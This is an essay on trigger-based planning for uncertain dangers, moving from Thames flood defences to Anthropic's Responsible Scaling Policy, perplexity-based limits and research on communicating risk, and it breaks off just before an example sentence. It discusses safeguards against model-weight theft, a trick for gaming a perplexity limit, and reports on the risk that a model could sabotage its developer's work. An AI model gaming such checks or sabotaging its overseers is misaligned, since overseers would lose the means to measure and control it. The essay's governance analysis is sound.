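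Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the sea can rise another 30 cm before a wall is too low, and raising the wall takes 15 years. If the sea might rise by as much as 10 mm a year, it could cover the last 15 cm in those 15 years, so work has to start when the sea has risen by 15 cm. In general,

trigger level = limit − (fastest plausible rate × lead time).

At 10 mm a year, the sea reaches the trigger in 15 years. At 3.6 mm a year, the estuary's average from 1990 to 2018, it takes about 42 years. The agency does not need to know which rate will occur, because its instructions are the same for both. It does need to defend 10 mm a year as the fastest plausible rate, so the plan still requires a forecast, but one that is much easier to make than a forecast of the date. If the sea rises slowly, the only drawback is that the agency finishes the wall about 27 years early.

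One real limit is how often the agency can close the Thames Barrier. Each closure makes the barrier more expensive to keep reliable and leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency wants no more than 50 a year on average. In roughly its first 40 years, the barrier closed about 200 times, or five times a year. As the sea rises, the agency will have to close the barrier more often or raise the walls upstream so that they can hold back more high tides without it.

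The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. Every ten years it revises the whole plan. It proposes to change only the dates for raising the defences, not the heights. After the first full review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the deadline for deciding how to replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040, while keeping all the options open.

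The sea was part of the reason, but the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* also reports that upgrading the defences will take significantly longer than people had thought. A longer lead time brings the decision forward even if the sea rises exactly as predicted, so planners should review their estimates of lead times as carefully as their estimates of the danger.

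The Thames is an easy case in several ways. The sea rises by millimetres a year, anyone can measure it, and competition between agencies does not make it rise faster. Even so, the agency cannot yet tell whether an apparent increase in river flows is real, because flows vary so much naturally.

### How much warning a trigger needs

With any trigger, people need time to notice that the condition holds, time to decide what to do, and time to put the measure in place, which is its lead time. The plan works only if

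gap ≥ detection time + decision time + lead time,

where the gap runs from the moment the condition first holds to the moment the harm occurs.

Suppose an AI laboratory intends to install much stronger protection against theft once its models can carry out a serious cyberattack on their own. It needs 2 months to test a model and be sure of the result, 1 month to decide, and 9 months to install the protection, so it needs 12 months' warning. If thieves might steal and use such a model within 6 months, the plan fails even with a more accurate test, because the protection could arrive 6 months late.

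The laboratory could have its engineers do most of the work in advance, so that only 3 months of it remain when the trigger is reached. The total is then 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 months, which just meets the condition, so a week's delay anywhere would make the plan fail. Managers could save most of another month by agreeing beforehand on what they will do. The laboratory could also choose an earlier warning sign, such as a model that finds a single serious security flaw. This lengthens the gap but causes more false alarms, since some models will show the early sign long before they become dangerous.

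Detection time also includes the wait for the next test. If a laboratory tests its models every three months, an ability that appears just after one test can go unnoticed for nearly three months. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its tests from three months to six because rushed tests were of lower quality. That is a sensible reason, but in the example a six-month wait for the next test would use up the whole gap.

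Nobody knows the gap exactly, so the condition may or may not hold. The chance that it fails is the fraction of real dangers that a government would miss, called m in the earlier example of building capacity. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 15 months. A 12-month response is then too late in 75% of cases and a 6-month response in 25%. With a 20% chance of danger, building capacity had an expected cost of 7 + 16m, which falls from 19 to 11 when the response time drops from 12 months to 6. The government should be willing to pay up to 8 for the advance work, more than twice what it paid for the capacity itself.

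### Anthropic's if-then commitments

AI developers have tried to use triggers too. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind from an AI company. Anthropic (2026) says the policy was meant to address risks that did not exist when it was written but could emerge quickly. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

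Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need. It also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. None of this required Anthropic to predict when or whether a model would reach a threshold.

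In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic could not determine that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore only had to claim that it could not rule the danger out, which is much weaker than claiming that the danger is likely.

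ASL-3 included classifiers, which are programs that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information. It also included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them at this limited speed would take a thief a long time. This gives staff longer to notice the theft, which lengthens the gap in the timing condition.

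Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but warned that models in the near future might, and used the time to prepare. It explained that launching Opus 4 under the stricter standard allowed it to develop and test the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. A false alarm would have used some extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions. The May 2025 decision is a good example of preparing for a harm without claiming that it is likely, partly because the preparation had fairly small downsides and was easy to reverse.

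### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. The first of several reasons it gave was that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

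Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous would struggle to persuade anyone else. American politics had also moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. And some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had said that a security standard capable of stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

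Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while others went ahead, less careful developers could take the lead, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to stop.

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless, but it lists stronger protection against theft by states as a recommendation for the industry. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

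People who had understood the pause as a firm promise criticised the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess both sides for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though the views are their own. They point out that the promise had always been conditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct it.

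Williams and Freund were rather negative at first about Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. They argued that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will damage its reputation less. A real pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report admitting a high risk will attract less attention. Other companies might weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the reason. And since Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress, they say it is still "grading its own homework".

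They became more positive after studying the details, because Anthropic had not removed any existing safeguard and no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They compared three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because they considered honesty about constraints better than a commitment that nobody would follow.

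This comparison is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause, and Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. But the constraint was partly Anthropic's own choice. If a company can drop a commitment because it no longer intends to keep it, outsiders should give less weight to its remaining commitments, including the new ones.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026 and was still in force at the start of July. It changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger that worries Anthropic.

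### What to measure

The tests of biological knowledge were ambiguous because they measured something close to the danger but did not show whether a model would help a real attacker. A developer could instead use a more precise measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure called perplexity (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, its average loss over N pieces is

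loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)/N,

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that gives the correct piece a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing each time between four equally likely pieces. Lower is better. The loss is the logarithmic score that people use to grade forecasters, applied to text.

Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Pachocki published OpenAI's results and proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman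 and Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on 30 November, with safeguards required before each step up in intelligence.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It gives a definite number, and it has remained informative while models have outgrown many other tests (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). It can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR of OpenAI's figures for 13 models, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

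The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Developers then teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave well through reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for good results. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same, so a limit on perplexity would have treated them as equals. On one measure of overall capability, however, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149.

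*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, even though they came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4 in pretraining, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking the agreement.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the effect on models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still grew about 52% as fast as among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on pretraining would at best roughly halve the pace. A dangerous ability that was 6 months away would then be about 11.5 months away, just short of the 12 months that the laboratory in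 the earlier example needed. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other methods.

Anthropic's chief science officer raised this objection, among others, on 4 December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures in reply to OpenAI's. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so the limit might make models less safe at a given level of ability.

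*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), describes a way to game a perplexity limit, in which a very capable model never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, and it complies with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was lifted. This overhang, as Larsen and colleagues call it, would leave people much less time to react to the next warning sign.

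Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm. They want it to cover training methods as well, and they want an independent body to judge compliance, which Pachocki did not specify. Because they think companies should slow down immediately, they have little need for a trigger and are not very worried that perplexity is hard to connect to particular dangers. That problem matters much more to people who want to slow down only when a danger appears, because nobody knows in advance which abilities a model with a given perplexity will have.

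| Indicator | How clear the reading is | How closely it follows the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the Thames Barrier | Anyone can count them | Closely, since frequent closures make the barrier less reliable |
| Quick tests of a model's knowledge of biology | The score is clear, but its meaning is disputed | Loosely, since knowledge may not be enough to make a weapon |
| Trials in which people do real laboratory work with a model's help | Ambiguous so far, and slow | Fairly closely |
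| Perplexity | Precise within one company, hard to compare between companies | Loosely, since it leaves out later training |

AI developers do not yet have an indicator that, like the barrier closures, is both easy to read and closely tied to the harm. Until they do, they should probably use several together. For example, a sudden fall in perplexity could trigger the slower but more relevant tests, instead of determining by itself whether a company may continue.

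### A delay without a warning sign

Some precautions do not depend on a warning sign. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. He said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

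*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose not to start training until its defences met a higher standard. Tying the delay to defences is attractive when warning signs are ambiguous, because engineers can check whether a security measure works more easily than whether a model could help make a weapon. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the standard, and it had no obligation to wait.

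Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much the delay helps depends on the danger. Engineers protecting the delayed model's weights from theft gain the full six weeks, since the weights cannot be stolen before the model exists. A government preparing for dangerous AI from any company may gain much less, because the delay does not bind Anthropic's competitors.

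Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this hopelessly short and compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI will need six more generations of Claude to become overwhelmingly capable. The waiting periods would then add up to 84 days. That might be enough to finish some preparations already under way, but not to start and finish one that takes 12 months. Anthropic describes the period as a first small step and an experiment.

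### How triggers fail

A trigger can fail because nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. Planners should therefore decide beforehand what they will do if a test result is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic treated an unclear result as a reason to add safeguards, which made sense because the safeguards were manageable. The same rule would be much harder to follow if the planned action were to stop training, since the tests might remain unclear for years.

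A plan works better when the response matches the strength of the evidence. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Instead of relying only on that judgement, the company published a report it had promised for models this capable, covering the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This was a modest step, in keeping with the limited evidence. A plan could also specify what to do if the evidence grew stronger, such as requiring outside testing or limiting how the company uses the model internally.

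Signals can also come too late. Planners often build in a safety margin by setting the trigger short of the dangerous level, but the same margin gives less time to respond when progress speeds up. Suppose a company sets its trigger 0.022 above the loss it considers dangerous. It would have had a year to respond at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but would have about seven weeks at the pace Cotra and Denain found for 2026. To keep a year's warning at the 2026 pace, it would need a margin of 0.156.

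Anthropic has had trouble establishing margins of this kind. Its first policy called for a buffer, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale, between the level at which tests raised a warning and the dangerous level. In October 2024, it reported that some tests had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The Thames planners need only an upper limit on how fast the sea can rise, but nobody has an equally credible limit on how fast AI capabilities can improve.

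A company that stops when it sees a warning sign may lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every company took the second approach, they could all agree that stronger safeguards were necessary and still not introduce them.

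A shared trigger such as Pachocki's could solve this problem, but only if each company can check that the others are complying. Companies use different data and different ways of dividing text into pieces, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a common test. The body would also need the power to inspect how companies train their models, which the companies may be reluctant to allow.

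People can also rewrite a trigger when it is about to apply. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Two weeks after Anthropic reported that the threshold for automating research was becoming hard to rule out, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. The new threshold is AI that doubles the rate of progress compared with 2018 to 2024, and Williams and Freund note that reaching it no longer obliges Anthropic to make that case.

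Even the new threshold may already be close. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which is near the threshold, although METR may have used a different baseline. Under version 3.0, a company that reaches the threshold has to pursue the relevant goals on its own published list.

Planners should still be able to change triggers. The Environment Agency was right to move its deadlines when it learned that the work would take longer, and Anthropic had learned that its tests were less informative than it had hoped. But the agency kept the heights the same and changed the dates at reviews it had scheduled years before. A company could similarly let its staff improve the tests at any time but require outside approval to raise a threshold or weaken the response it triggers, especially when a model is already close to the threshold.

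## Saying that a risk is possible without being heard to say it is likely

When Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, it said only that it could not rule out a danger. A hurried reader could still have concluded that the model was probably dangerous. This misunderstanding is a problem for planners because sceptics who think they heard "likely" will reject the preparation along with the forecast, and other people will feel misled if the harm never comes. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such claims, mostly using statements about laptop batteries and climate projections.

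### "Can", "could" and "possible"

Suppose a firm tests 100 laptop batteries and they last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) asked people to complete sentences about results like these. People said that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it "can" last 3.5, which very few batteries do. Yet when people read that something "can" happen, they took it to be fairly probable.

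Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the same pattern in five experiments in Norwegian and English on global warming, sea-level rise and similar topics. Participants used "can", "could", "may" and "possible" for the highest values on a graph, regardless of how probable those values were, but still thought they had a substantial chance of occurring.

In one experiment in *How much will the sea level rise?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2017), 98 Americans saw a chart of sea-level projections, and about a third of them completed the sentence "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches". On average, the rises they chose occurred in 25% of the projections, but they gave those rises a 58% chance of happening.

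Ambiguity may explain part of this gap. If the sea rises 16 inches, it has also risen 14, so someone who wrote "14" may have meant "at least 14". Counted that way, the rises people chose occurred in about 50% of the projections, close to 58%. But *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) tested this explanation on other predictions. Only a minority of people read them as "at least" or "at most", and those people did not give higher probabilities.

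The same researchers found that people's tendency to name extreme values depends on the phrase used. When 114 British residents chose their own phrase as well as the value, only about 15% of the usable answers named an extreme value. Most people predicted the most common outcome but still overestimated its probability.

Someone who says that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 is probably describing the worst and earliest outcome they take seriously. A listener who doesn't know the other outcomes the speaker has in mind may think they mean the odds are close to even.

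### Likelihood words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to avoid this problem by giving its probability phrases fixed meanings. In its reports, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probabilities the IPCC meant by such phrases. Some volunteers saw only the phrases, some could also look up the official definitions, and the rest saw a range of numbers next to each phrase.

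| Term | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the typical volunteer took "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance, the same as "unlikely". A writer who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" may therefore leave readers thinking the risk is much larger than intended. Putting numbers in the sentence helped somewhat, reducing the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

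Some of the low-probability sentences contained a second negative. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", which is confusing whatever the probability. But a larger study found the same general pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the study, which collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words reduced the error.

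A probability's number should also come before the word for it, because people seem to give most weight to whatever comes first. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it. With "20% chance (unlikely)", answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one.

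Another drawback of "unlikely" is that it tends to direct readers to reasons why the event would not happen. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They took "unlikely" to mean a probability of about 24% and "a small possibility" about 19%. But when they had to pick a reason to complete the sentence, 97% of those who read "unlikely" picked a reason why the event would not happen, against 20% of those who read "a small possibility" (φ = 0.78, where 0 is no association and 1 a perfect one). People were also more inclined to think that a scientist disagreed with other scientists if the scientist said "unlikely" (48% against 22%, φ = 0.31).

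The size of the effect varies. When the researchers put the phrases into newspaper headlines, "a small possibility" raised perceived agreement among scientists by 1.17 standard deviations for a temperature forecast but only 0.21 for a rainfall forecast. In another experiment, with 802 people, the wording did not change how concerned they were.

The phrase "a small possibility" suits a planner well because people take it to mean a slightly lower probability than "unlikely" but still keep in mind that the event might happen. The phrase isn't enough by itself to describe a 2% risk, since people would still take it to mean something nearer 20%.

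### Imagining the event

Planners often describe a danger as a story, which can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's results over the season.

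Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but this did not make it seem any more likely than imagining it alone did. He concluded that an event seems more likely once it comes easily to mind, even if nobody has given a reason for it. These were small experiments on students, and the effect did not appear for one of the predictions, so we cannot infer from them how much a detailed AI scenario changes anyone's estimate. They do suggest the simple precaution of asking the audience to also imagine the harm not happening.

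### Messages about AI risk

Some critics worry that talk of an AI catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this by showing headlines about AI to people in the United States and Britain. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. People remained much more worried about the present harms, whichever headlines they read.

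A longer argument can substantially raise estimates of the risk among people who are already interested. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to come, and the survey had no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about the public. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because nearly everyone already agreed before the talk.

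Claims about extinction may not even win much support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of AI messages on 1,063 people, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. A campaigner could reasonably talk about jobs instead, but a planner who wants money to protect AI models from theft by a foreign state cannot justify it by pointing to unemployment, and will eventually have to explain the remote danger.

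### *AI 2027* and its date

*AI 2027* is the most prominent recent case of people hearing a possible scenario as a prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors began work on it in 2024, when his median date for an intelligence explosion was 2027. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander introduced the scenario in an Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that they kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that year the most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one in five chance that AI would develop at least that quickly.

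Many newspapers missed all this. After the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several reported that the forecasters had moved back their predicted date for the end of the world. The headline in *Inc.* began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". This was wrong even as a description of the story. By Alexander's summary, in one ending AI systems with the wrong goals could turn on humans in 2030 at the earliest, and in the other the developers succeed in giving them the right goals.

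The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the year it had previously considered most likely with new figures based on medians. This is like reporting a pay rise at a firm after comparing the most common salary one year with the median salary the next.

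| Forecaster | Median date for AGI, April 2025 | Median date for AGI, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

Comparing the 2027 in the title with Kokotajlo's new median instead would make the change look a year larger. The four newspapers also attributed the wrong forecast to him. The project's website showed the model's results with Lifland's assumptions by default, and the newspapers took these to be Kokotajlo's view. Someone who compared 2027 with Lifland's median of January 2035 would think the forecast had slipped by more than seven years, when neither man's had moved by even four. The newspapers were right about the direction, since both men had become less worried about the next few years, but by April the group was moving its dates earlier again.

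The AI Futures Project accepted a little of the blame for not having reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

The way *AI 2027* was presented seems to have contributed more than that to the misreading. Its title, the only part most people saw, names a single year. In the launch post, Alexander summarised the story with "we think that", followed by a list of things that "will" happen, and only afterwards asked whether the authors really expected events to move so fast, answering "Sort of no". He also introduced Kokotajlo as having predicted the previous four years of AI with remarkable accuracy, which encourages readers to treat the new story as a prophecy. He hoped the scenario would make a "3-5 year timeline feel plausible", and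 Carroll's experiments suggest that a vivid story can do this whether or not the evidence supports it. Both of the scenario's endings follow the same fast development of AI, so readers imagine fast progress whichever ending they read.

In defence of *AI 2027*, a story has to happen in some year, and other people could later score this one only because it gave dates. *AI 2027* also stated its uncertainty several times, including in the foreword and the launch post, where journalists could have found it. Newspapers are to blame for the claim that it predicted the end of humanity in 2027. But a subtitle such as "a one in five scenario" could have prevented much of the belief that its authors expected superhuman AI that year.

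### Swine flu and RCP8.5

The British government had a similar experience with a new strain of influenza, known as swine flu. In July 2009, it told the National Health Service to plan for between 19,000 and 65,000 deaths. The upper figure was a "reasonable worst case", in which 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die. With about 62 million people, that gives

62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000.

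Officials needed a worst-case figure to decide how many hospital beds and how much medicine to prepare. Newspapers put that figure, 65,000 deaths, in their headlines, and many readers took it as a forecast. Officials cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths by September and to 1,000 by late October. Deirdre Hine's official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), put the number of known deaths at 457.

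The figure of 65,000 was about 140 times too high as a forecast, but the government never meant it as one, and Hine judged the overall response proportionate and effective. The government made the misunderstanding easier by giving a top value without a probability, which is how people use "can" in the battery experiments. "Reasonable" may also have sounded like "reasonably likely". But the government lowered the figure quickly as evidence came in, and it could show the two assumptions behind it, so a critic could argue about the death rate instead of guessing at the officials' motives.

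Climate scientists had the same problem with RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions keep rising throughout the century, leading to more than 4 °C of warming by 2100. *RCP 8.5: A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions* (Riahi et al., 2011) presented it as a baseline, meaning a future without climate policy, and assumed high population growth and slow technological progress. Many later researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual", which sounds like the future we should expect if nothing changes.

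In a 2020 *Nature* article, *Emissions: the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 requires coal use to increase about fivefold by the end of the century, although coal use had already roughly levelled off. They wanted scientists to keep using the scenario to study extreme risks, but to stop presenting it as the most likely result of doing nothing. In 2021 the IPCC also described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, but it did not rule out comparable warming, because the climate could be more sensitive than expected.

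The original name was accurate enough, but later users of the scenario kept the name and dropped the assumptions. The same could happen to an AI scenario that other researchers use as a standard test for their plans. Putting the qualification in the name, as in "the high-emissions scenario", can make this less likely, because people who cite a work usually keep at least the name.

### The cost of false alarms

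People may stop responding to warnings if too many are false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The best evidence comes from weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States, where about three quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms at the time. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people in places where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

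It is less clear how this happens. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people in places with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but that people's impressions of how many alarms had been false had little to do with the actual number. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants in an experiment read a forecast and decide whether to treat roads against ice. False alarms lowered participants' trust and made their decisions worse, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not help much. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

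A warning that something is possible can be correct even if the event never happens. Suppose a planner warns of ten unrelated dangers and correctly gives each a 10% chance. The probability that none of them occurs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so that outcome would be unremarkable. But if the public heard each warning as "50%", people would reasonably conclude that the planner exaggerates, because they would expect all ten dangers to fail to occur only about once in a thousand cases (0.5¹⁰).

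The cry-wolf effect probably carries over to warnings that something is possible when people mistake them for predictions. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that stating the probability can reduce the damage, but their participants made many similar decisions and soon learned how each one turned out, which gave them practice that nobody gets with AI catastrophes.

People can also lose patience with warnings they understood perfectly well, if each one is expensive. A planner can include this in the break-even rule. Let f be the cost in lost trust when the planner prepares and the harm does not occur. With C, e, L and p as before, preparing is worthwhile if

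C + f(1 − p) < peL, or p > (C + f)/(eL + f).

In the earlier example, the preparation cost 1 and averted 40% of a loss of 100, so it broke even if the risk had a 2.5% probability. If a false alarm also causes a loss of 1 through reduced trust, the break-even probability rises to 2/41, or about 4.9%. Someone who puts the risk at 4% should then skip the measure or find a less public way to do it. But people also lose trust in officials who knew about a danger and did not mention it.

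### A form of words

An honest and useful statement about a possible harm needs five parts: what might happen, the grounds for thinking so, the probability or range if the speaker has one, why the action is worth taking anyway, and what would change the plan. Take this invented sentence, which resembles many real ones:

> AI will escape human control within five years, so the government must test every advanced model.

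With invented figures for the costs and the probability, a planner could write instead:

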